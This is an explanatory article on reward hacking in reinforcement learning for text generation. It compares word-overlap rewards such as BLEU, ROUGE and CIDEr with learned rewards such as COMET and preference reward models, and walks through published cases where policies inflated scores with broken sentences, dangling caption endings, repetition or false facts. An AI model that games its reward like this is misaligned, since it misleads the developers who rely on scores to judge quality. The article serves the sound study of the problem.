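# How word-overlap and learned rewards are exploited in training language models, and whether combining them helps

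## Word-overlap scores, learned scores and what it means to exploit them

Language models that translate, summarize or answer questions first learn by imitating text. Developers then often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an output, a scoring program rates it, and a training algorithm makes highly rated outputs more likely. The rating is called the reward, and rewards for generated text come in two main kinds. A word-overlap reward, or lexical reward, counts the words or characters that an output shares with a reference, a text that people have accepted as a good answer. The best-known examples are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization. A learned reward comes from a neural network, usually one trained on human judgements. Examples include the translation metrics COMET and BLEURT, and the preference reward models used to train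 chat assistants.

The two kinds can disagree about a single sentence. Take the German "Der Arzt hat den Patienten gestern nicht operiert", the reference "The doctor did not operate on the patient yesterday", and two candidate translations:

- A: "The doctor did operate on the patient yesterday."
- B: "Yesterday the doctor performed no surgery on the patient."

Candidate A repeats the reference but leaves out the word "not", which reverses the meaning. Candidate B keeps the meaning but words it differently. BLEU gives A about 0.61 out of 1 and B exactly 0. A human rater would score B far higher than A, and so would a network that had learned well from such raters. Only testing can show how reliably real learned metrics catch a missing "not".

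### The training objective

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy: a rule π that gives each possible output y a probability π(y|x), where x is the input, here the German sentence. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for that output. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

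The left-hand term is the expected reward, and the right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard objective for training on human preferences.

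*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With BLEU as the reward, this multiplies the odds of the wrong translation A against the right translation B by 1.8 when β = 1 and by about 450 when β = 0.1. Optimization pressure means how hard training selects for reward. It increases with a smaller β, more training steps or a larger pool of samples to choose from.

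### Counting shared words

Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts: a candidate earns credit for an n-gram at most as often as the reference contains it, so a string of ten "the"s cannot score full marks. A brevity penalty BP lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference, which could otherwise reach high precision by leaving out everything difficult. With c for the candidate's length and ℓ for the reference's length,

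$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>\ell\\ e^{\,1-\ell/c} & c\le \ell\end{cases}$$

For candidate A, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the four precisions are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5. Their geometric mean is 0.69, and the penalty for being one word short lowers the score to 0.61. Candidate B has precisions of 6/9, 3/8, 1/7 and 0/6, and the single zero makes its score zero. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where counts pool over many sentences and zeros are rare. People who use it as a reward for single sentences usually add smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small number, but B still scores far below A.

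ROUGE instead divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, so it measures how much of the reference a summary covers. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words and combines precision with recall. In *ROUGE*, Lin uses a small example to show how much the scores depend on which variant of ROUGE is chosen. The reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, gives them the same score although they describe opposite events. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and gives them 0.75 and 0.5 respectively. But it also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", which contains every word of the reference.

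### Fitting a score to human judgements

COMET starts from a network that already represents text in many languages. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, use it to turn the source sentence, the candidate and the reference into one vector each. A small additional network takes the candidate and reference vectors, along with products and differences that compare the candidate with both other texts, and returns a number. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared difference between that number and a human score:

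$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i,h_i,t_i)-q_i\big)^2$$

Here s is the source, h the candidate, t the reference and q the human score. In one version, q is the amount of editing a person needed to repair the translation. In another, it comes from errors that trained annotators marked, with a minor error counting 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 10. Rei and colleagues also trained a version on pairs of translations to place the better one closer to the source and the reference than the worse one, by at least a set margin.

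The pair-trained version of COMET did best in most of Rei and colleagues' tests. On English-to-German data from 2019, they report a Kendall correlation (correctly ordered pairs minus wrongly ordered pairs, divided by all pairs) of 0.427 for this version, 0.321 for chrF and 0.248 for BLEU. This means COMET put 71% of pairs in the right order, a substantial improvement on 66% for chrF and 62% for BLEU. It still got nearly three pairs in ten wrong, even though the test data excluded pairs whose human scores were within 25 points of each other.

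BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) reads the candidate and the reference together, without the source, and is likewise trained to minimize squared error against human ratings. Ratings are scarce, often only a few thousand, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on about 6.5 million synthetic sentence pairs, made by paraphrasing or damaging sentences from Wikipedia. The network learned to predict nine signals for these pairs, including BLEU and ROUGE. BLEURT may therefore retain some of the sensitivities of word-overlap scores, and the two kinds of reward may make related mistakes. Sellam and colleagues also warn of "quality drift", in which a metric fitted to ratings of 2015 systems may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. Reinforcement learning can produce such a drift within one training run, since the policy's outputs move away from anything the raters saw.

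For open-ended tasks, developers more often collect choices than ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for this kind of data, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the rater prefers y₁ to y₂:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

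A gap of 1 between two answers' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. The model assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that raters' choices reflect these strengths with some noise, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Training fits the network by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l is the one the rater rejected.

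This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing, and a score of 2.4 means little on its own. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) goes further and argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough when the score is used only to pick the best of several samples. In the penalized objective above, however, the gap between two scores is exponentiated, so a reward model with larger gaps changes the policy more than one that ranks the answers in the same order with smaller gaps.

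### One kind of object, two fields

A preference reward model and a metric like COMET both take a text and return a number that should agree with human judgement. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that they are the same kind of object, studied by two research fields that have had little contact. To measure this, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, then searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cite for words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of all citations were between the fields. In papers on reward models, almost 40% of citations were to other work on reward models. Keyword matching is imprecise (the word "policy" counts as a sign of reward modelling), but the pattern held in every year.

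Two small experiments suggest that the separation has a downside. The first used COMETKiwi, a quality-estimation metric from 2022, which scores a translation from the source text without a reference. It has 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On a reward-model benchmark of hard translation pairs, Gehrmann found that it picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English, GPT-4o did better, with 77% against 59%, so the metric's advantage holds only for some languages. The second experiment compared a dedicated metric with several language models at judging whether an article supports its summary. The metric reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, and the best language model reached 0.50.

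Gehrmann nevertheless advises against merging the fields, citing Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Anyone who trains on a score therefore needs a held-out judge, a person or metric that took no part in training, to check the result. The judge is most useful when its flaws differ from those of the reward.

### Between counting and learning

Several common scores fit neither description neatly. BERTScore represents each token (a word or word piece) as an embedding, a vector that depends on the token's context, and matches every candidate token to the most similar reference token. The embeddings come from a trained network, but the matching rule is handwritten and uses no human ratings; Sellam and colleagues call such metrics hybrids. BARTScore uses the probability that BART, a pretrained text generator, would produce one text given the other.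 A language model can also be prompted to judge an output by writing a grade or critique, which a program converts into a reward.

Discussions of rewards tend to conflate three separate properties: whether a score is learned, whether it uses a reference, and whether it can change during policy training. BLEU has no weights to train. COMET has many, but developers normally freeze them before policy training starts, so the same output earns the same score throughout. A preference reward model can also stay frozen, or its developers can collect new judgements of the policy's latest outputs and retrain it.

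| Score | Basis | Reference text | Can developers retrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | counts of words or characters | required | no |
| BERTScore | pretrained embeddings and a matching rule | required | only by changing the network underneath |
| BARTScore | generation probability | optional; the source can take its place | yes |
| COMET, BLEURT | network fitted to human ratings | required | yes |
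| COMETKiwi | network fitted to human ratings | none | yes |
| Preference reward model | network fitted to pairwise choices | usually none | yes, even between rounds of policy training |
| Prompted judge | general language model with instructions | optional | yes, or they can rewrite the instructions |

Comparing BLEU with a preference reward model changes two things at once, because the reward model uses a neural network and does not use a reference. If one of the two scores proves easier to exploit, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference is responsible. Comparing BLEU with COMET is cleaner because both use the reference, although COMET also uses the source.

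### How training uses the score

Minimum risk training is the older of two algorithms that matter here; Shen and colleagues applied it to neural machine translation in 2016. For each source sentence it proceeds as follows:

1. The model samples a set of candidate translations.
2. The metric scores each candidate. The candidate's risk is its shortfall, for example 1 minus BLEU.
3. The algorithm rescales the model's probabilities so that they sum to one over the sampled set, and uses them to average the risks.
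4. An update to the model's weights lowers that average. Candidates with less risk than the average become more probable, and candidates with more risk become less probable.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, dates from 2024 and is common in the training of reasoning models. It also samples a group of outputs for each prompt and scores them all. As Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, notes, it uses the group's average reward as the baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward that the policy can expect, and GRPO does without it. It still needs a reward for every output. The usual version also divides by the spread of the group, so that output i gets the advantage

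$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. An update then raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one. The KL penalty and a cap on the size of each step limit the change.

Suppose the model samples only candidates A and B from the opening example, and BLEU scores them 0.61 and 0. Under either algorithm, the next update makes the false translation more likely. A larger gap between the scores produces a stronger push in minimum risk training, but in GRPO the division cancels the size of the gap, so scores of 0.31 and 0.30 would produce the same pair of advantages as 0.61 and 0. Small and possibly meaningless differences in a metric can therefore steer the policy as strongly as large ones under GRPO. Both algorithms need only one number per output, so an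 experimenter can replace BLEU with COMET without changing the rest of the program.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or exploitation, occurs when the reward rises during training while true quality stalls or falls. The reward is a proxy for true quality, which researchers usually approximate with careful human judgement. Reward and true quality tend to rise together early in training. Wang and colleagues attribute the later split to strong optimization, which leads the policy to produce kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

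When could a proxy be safe from this? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

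The rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses a true preference among the eight possible choices of rooms. But this second proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is truly worth 1. The proxy ranks this above always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, which scores 0.9 on average but is truly worth 1.9.

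The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy whose probabilities can all be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for taking it there. Each reward's sum has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other.

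Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of policies, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this result by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. A language model is closer to the earlier case than to a finite set of policies, because its probabilities vary continuously. The match is imperfect because a network with a limited number of weights cannot produce every combination of probabilities.

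Considering only policies that already score well by the proxy does not help, because that set also has volume. The same is true of the set of policies close to the starting model. A KL penalty can therefore limit how far a hack goes, but it cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable. The theorem applies equally to BLEU, COMET and a mixed reward, which combines two scores into one signal and is still a proxy.

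The standard is also strict, because one reversed pair anywhere makes a proxy hackable, and training may never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. This definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. For example, a translation metric is hackable if the system that maximizes it translates worse than the system did before training. An extreme case would be a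 system that answers every input with a universal adversarial translation, one fixed sentence that the metric scores highly whatever the reference is.

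## How a policy exploits a word-overlap reward

One fixed sentence would earn little from BLEU or ROUGE, because it shares few words with most references. To exploit these scores, a policy has to write text that suits each input. Consider a news summary whose reference reads "The company will not cut jobs at its Ohio plant this year", and two candidates:

- C: "The company will cut jobs at its Ohio plant this year."
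- D: "The firm has ruled out layoffs at the Ohio factory until January."

D is faithful, but C reports the opposite of what happened. Researchers who train on ROUGE often use its F1 form, which balances precision and recall. F1 is twice the number of matching words or word pairs, divided by the total number in the candidate and the reference. All 11 of C's words appear in the 12-word reference, as do 9 of its 10 word pairs (all but "will cut"). Only 3 of D's 12 words match: "the", "at" and "Ohio". Its second "the" doesn't count because the reference contains only one. None of D's 11 word pairs match.

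| | ROUGE-1 (words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | ROUGE-L (longest shared series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, false | 22/23 = 0.96 | 18/21 = 0.86 | 22/23 = 0.96 |
| D, faithful | 6/24 = 0.25 | 0/22 = 0 | 6/24 = 0.25 |

The score is too low for good text (D) and too high for bad text (C). If C had kept "not" and dropped "its", all three of its scores would be the same, because ROUGE penalizes dropping a word that reverses the meaning as much as dropping one that hardly matters. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) set two requirements for a metric: captions that people consider good should score high, and captions that score high should be good. D's low score violates the first requirement, and C's high score violates the second.

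When a policy is uncertain what the reference says, ROUGE rewards it no more for getting "not" right than for getting "its" right. ROUGE doesn't reward leaving out "not". A summary that repeated the whole reference would score 1, so a policy that could predict the reference would keep the word.

### Writing without sight of the reference

The scoring program reads the reference, but the policy sees only the source. It therefore cannot copy the reference, unless it passes over a small dataset so often that it memorizes the answers. What it can learn is which text overlaps most, on average, with the references that people might have written for such a source:

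$$\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p(t\mid x)}\,[\,\text{overlap}(y,t)\,]$$

Here p(t|x) is the probability of reference t given source x. The policy must work out roughly what the source says before it can predict the reference's words, which limits exploitation considerably. But the output that best predicts those words isn't necessarily a good text.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose an output has n words, of which k match a reference of m words on average, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2k/(n+m). The policy now considers adding a word that has a probability p of earning one more match. The expected score becomes 2(k+p)/(n+m+1), which is higher than before exactly when

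$$p>\frac{k}{n+m}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

At an F1 score of 0.4, adding any word with more than a 20% chance of matching the reference raises the expected score. If the reference is equally likely to say that profits "rose" or "fell", the policy scores higher on average by writing both. Recall alone rewards adding any word that might match. With precision alone, a word helps only if its chance of matching is higher than the output's current average. This favours short outputs, so BLEU adds a brevity penalty.

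Such hedging lowers the score more when the metric counts longer n-grams, because a stray word breaks up the runs of words around it. Exploits of BLEU and similar scores are therefore likely to preserve common runs. A policy can add stock phrases, write to the length that scores best, translate literally where a freer wording would read better, or list likely words where doing so does little harm to the score.

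How much these habits raise the reward depends on the references. With only one reference, nearly every paraphrase scores too low. BLEU can use several references and credits an n-gram that occurs in any of them, which helps paraphrases but also guesswork. A phrase with a 10% chance of occurring in one reference has a 41% chance of occurring in at least one of five independent ones. If references are unusually long or short, the policy learns their length along with their content. Weak references also limit what the policy can gain from writing well. When Liu and colleagues had raters check 505 human captions from COCO, a standard image set with at least five captions per image, the raters judged 13% of the captions bad.

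A policy can guess a reference's words more accurately when references are predictable. Captions and headlines use many set phrases, and a system that has learned them can outscore a person who writes freely. Liu and colleagues note that human captions scored lower on the standard overlap metrics than captions from the systems that won the 2015 COCO challenge, although people were still much better at the task. When the reference is a single number or name, overlap scoring is almost the same as exact-answer checking.

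### Translation: higher BLEU, unchanged human ratings

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, were among the first to train neural text generators on BLEU and ROUGE. They used REINFORCE, which samples an output and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. Their method, MIXER, started from a model trained to imitate references, because a random policy choosing from about 10,000 words at every step almost never produced a sample that earned any reward. MIXER first applied the reward to only the last two or three words of each output, then extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole text.

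Compared with imitation alone, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. Ranzato and colleagues did not collect human ratings, but they scored the headline models on the metric not used in training. Training on BLEU also raised ROUGE-2, to 15.1, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. The two metrics measure much the same thing, so a drop this large suggests that the policy learned something specific to ROUGE-2. Longer output is a likely explanation, since their ROUGE-2 measured only recall and did not penalize extra words.

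A year later Google ran the experiment at a much larger scale and asked people to judge the results. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes GLEU, a reward designed for single sentences, which pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. The reference for the German sentence about the doctor has 30 such n-grams, and GLEU gives the false translation 20/30 and the faithful one 10/30. Like BLEU, it scores the false translation higher, though the gap is narrower.

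Averaged over eight models, training on GLEU raised English-to-French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92. English-to-German BLEU slipped from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development set. Google then combined eight English-to-French models into one system and asked raters to score 500 of its translations from 0 to 6:

| System | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
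| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based to the neural system raised BLEU by 3.35 and human ratings by 0.59 points. At that rate, the further gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised ratings by about 0.14 points, but they did not rise. Google's engineers offer three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what raters value. They could not tell which of these explained the result, and they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

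Their tuning results indicate that about half of the BLEU gain from reinforcement learning was also available from two simple rules. The decoder, which searches for the best translation, could use handwritten corrections for length and for source words left untranslated. Without either correction, reinforcement learning raised development-set BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0, a gain of 1.7. With the best setting of both, the gain was 0.8. Learning to correct length and coverage improves a system that leaves words out, but raters will not notice the difference in a system that already has the rules. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that reinforcement learning rarely adds much to a strong baseline.

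### Summaries: higher ROUGE, lower human ratings

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found that quality fell as the reward rose, whereas in Google's result it only stalled. They trained a summarizer on CNN and Daily Mail news articles in three ways: by imitation, by reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, and by both at once. Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written it.

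| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The most common fault in the reward-trained summaries was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a Formula One report contains "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and ends with stray full stops around "In" and "And". The inequality above would explain such endings. When the ROUGE-L score is near 0.4, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has a better than 20% chance of extending the longest common subsequence, as short, common words often do.

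The same summary also earned credit for a factual error. It states that Jenson Button out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg, but Button did not start the race. The reference has almost the same wording about Lewis Hamilton, so only the name fails to match. The summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

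The model trained on both objectives kept about two fifths of the ROUGE-L gain, and people rated it above the imitation model on readability and relevance. ROUGE-L was the only reward, since the second objective was to keep predicting the words of human summaries. That objective works much like a KL penalty because it discourages the policy from producing text that people do not write. The result suggests that ROUGE contains a useful signal, and that optimizing it improves the policy up to a point, before the policy starts mainly exploiting the metric.

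### Captions that stop in mid-phrase

Image captioning provides the most precise measurements of an exploit. Its favourite reward, CIDEr, compares a caption's n-grams with those of several human captions and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the whole dataset. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, sampled a caption for each image and used as its baseline the score of the caption that the model would produce at test time. They trained the same model on each of four metrics and evaluated every version on all four. The first row below gives the imitation model's scores, and the other rows give the change from them:

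| Trained on | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | **+15.4** | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | **+4.6** | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | **+3.1** | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | **+1.8** |

Each metric rose most for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr, BLEU or ROUGE-L also raised the other scores, which could mean that the captions improved or that overlap metrics share weaknesses. But training on METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and word stems and gives most weight to recall, pushed the other three scores below their starting points.

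Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr-D, a version of CIDEr that guards against gaming by clipping repeated n-grams and penalizing unusual lengths. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" still dominated the gains at first, when the scoring program did not count the marker that ends a caption. Once they counted the marker as a word, an ending like "with a" no longer matched how human captions end, and they report that the problem disappeared.

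The exploit reappeared in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018), where 46% of the captions from a model trained with the self-critical method ended in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". The imitation model used as the starting point produced no such endings. One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr score of 160, far above the average.

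Guo and colleagues then cut off the bad endings and scored the captions again, and CIDEr fell from 101.8 to 96.1. The imitation model had scored 89.8, so meaningless fragments accounted for 5.7 of the 12 points gained in training, or nearly half. A second model, which could attend to different parts of the image, lost 4.9 of the 10.6 points it had gained. The rest of the gains may reflect better captions or subtler exploits, but this test doesn't show which.

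To prevent the bad endings, they restricted the policy at each step to words that completed a sequence of three or four words found at least five times in the training captions. This reduced the options from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average and eliminated the bad endings. In 1,000 comparisons over 200 images, volunteers preferred the restricted attention model 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, with 349 ties, although the restricted model had the lower CIDEr score (102.0 against 105.7). When a small neural language model replaced the list of allowed sequences, CIDEr reached 105.9 with no bad endings, so a high score did not require them, at least on these images.

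Liu and colleagues tested SPICE, which parses captions into objects, attributes and relations and counts how many of these facts match, instead of counting phrases. On existing captions, SPICE agreed with human judgement better than BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE or CIDEr, and it ranked human captions above machine ones. But a policy trained on SPICE wrote long, repetitive sentences. For a picture of a fire engine, it produced "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" and continued until it ran out of space. SPICE largely ignores grammar, so adding another clause barely lowers the score and may mention another correct fact. Its high correlation with human judgement was measured on captions that no one had optimized for SPICE, so it is weak evidence of how well SPICE judges the captions a policy finds when searching for a high score.

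Overlap rewards did improve captions in the same study. Raters judged captions for 492 images and found 38% of the imitation model's acceptable. A policy trained on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE did significantly better. A second policy, trained on SPICE plus CIDEr, beat the first by 4 percentage points, even though it scored lower on all four of those metrics. Raters accepted 87% of human captions, far more than they did for either policy.

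### Did the reward cause the gains?

All of this assumes that the policy responds to its reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that much of the improvement in translation came instead from what they call the peakiness effect, in which likely words become even likelier, even when a less likely word would be better. A model already trained by imitation puts most of its probability on a few words at each step. REINFORCE samples from the model, so it mostly draws those words. BLEU is never negative, so the update either raises a drawn word's probability or leaves it unchanged.

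They tested the argument by replacing the BLEU reward with a constant reward of 1 for every output. On German-to-English translation, BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the BLEU reward and to 30.72 with the constant one. During training with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the model's word choices, which measures how spread out they are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

A simulation with about 30,000 possible words gave the correct word a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words a reward of 1, and all others 0. Within 100,000 updates, the correct word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates. In the real translation model, when the reference word was not the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

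Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In the first, the model had already learned from the same kind of text, transcribed talks, on which it now received rewards. Gains were small there, at most about 0.5 BLEU. In the second, the model came from a different domain and had more to learn:

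| Training signal | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU, basic policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU, minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the new domain, a constant reward sharpened the model's distribution even more than BLEU did but brought no improvement, so sharpening cannot explain gains of 4 to 7 points. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the samples more varied, also moved more reference words up from the lowest ranks. Subtracting a running average from the reward helped because below-average outputs then lose probability. Choshen and colleagues had found that centring the reward this way stopped learning altogether, and the two papers do not fully explain the difference.

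These results are consistent if the reward's effect depends on how much the policy has left to learn. Choshen and colleagues drew their imitation and reinforcement data from the same collection, a setup in which Kiegeland and Kreutzer also saw little gain. But both papers measured success in BLEU, so they show when a policy follows its reward but not whether the translations improved. A policy that barely responds to its reward also has little chance to exploit it, which may be one reason Google's translations did not get worse.

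### Overlap rewards in current training

Current algorithms respond to the reward more directly. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, so a constant reward gives every output an advantage of zero and leaves the policy unchanged. The effect that Choshen and colleagues produced with a constant reward therefore can't occur under GRPO.

Overlap rewards are in use again with these algorithms. BLEUBERI applies BLEU to instruction following, and MT-R1-Zero applies it to translation. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) still describes CIDEr as the standard reward for self-critical caption training. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) computes BLEU for each output directly on the graphics processor, which cuts the time for 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens from 764 to 19 milliseconds. Filipek measures speed and numerical accuracy, but not the quality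 of the resulting models. Faster scoring lets developers sample more outputs and train for longer, and both increase the optimization pressure on a score whose weaknesses the captioning experiments had already exposed.

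## How a policy exploits a learned reward

ROUGE-1 gave the false summary of the Ohio story almost four times the score of the faithful one, and anyone who knew the formula could have predicted this before training began. A learned reward can avoid that error, because a network fitted to human ratings can learn that "has ruled out layoffs" means roughly the same as "will not cut jobs". But nobody can tell from its millions of weights which bad texts it will score highly. Its developers know only how often it agreed with people on a test set, and during training the policy starts to write texts unlike any in that set.

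### How rare errors become common

The exploitation of a frozen learned reward usually runs as follows:

1. People rate or compare outputs from existing systems. The network learns to reproduce their judgements and does well on held-out examples of the same kind.
2. The policy starts out writing similar text. Most scores are about right, so training on them improves the policy.
3. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The policy drifts towards lengths, phrasings and mistakes that the raters rarely or never saw.
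4. On these texts the score is an extrapolation, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.
5. Outputs with scores that are too low become rarer, and outputs with scores that are too high become more common. The errors that survive in the policy's writing are therefore mostly upward ones.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the last step to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

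Training can make a bad output common even if the starting model rarely produces it. Suppose the starting model produces one kind of bad output once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward for it is 1 point higher than for anything else. The solution to the penalized objective multiplies the odds of that output by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the bad output's share rises from 0.1% to 96%. A test set drawn from the starting model would hardly reveal the flaw, since only one text in 1,000 would show it.

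Not every error makes quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward X̂ that equals true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with score x̂ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

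If the noise in a reward varies as much as quality does, half of every gain in reward is a gain in quality, so the policy keeps improving, but by less than its reward suggests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which the reward is too high by the same amount for every output. This reward still ranks the outputs correctly, so picking the highest-scoring sample does no harm.

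Quality falls only if the learned reward's error grows in the direction that training moves the policy. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward network may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then keep adding text after it has stopped helping.

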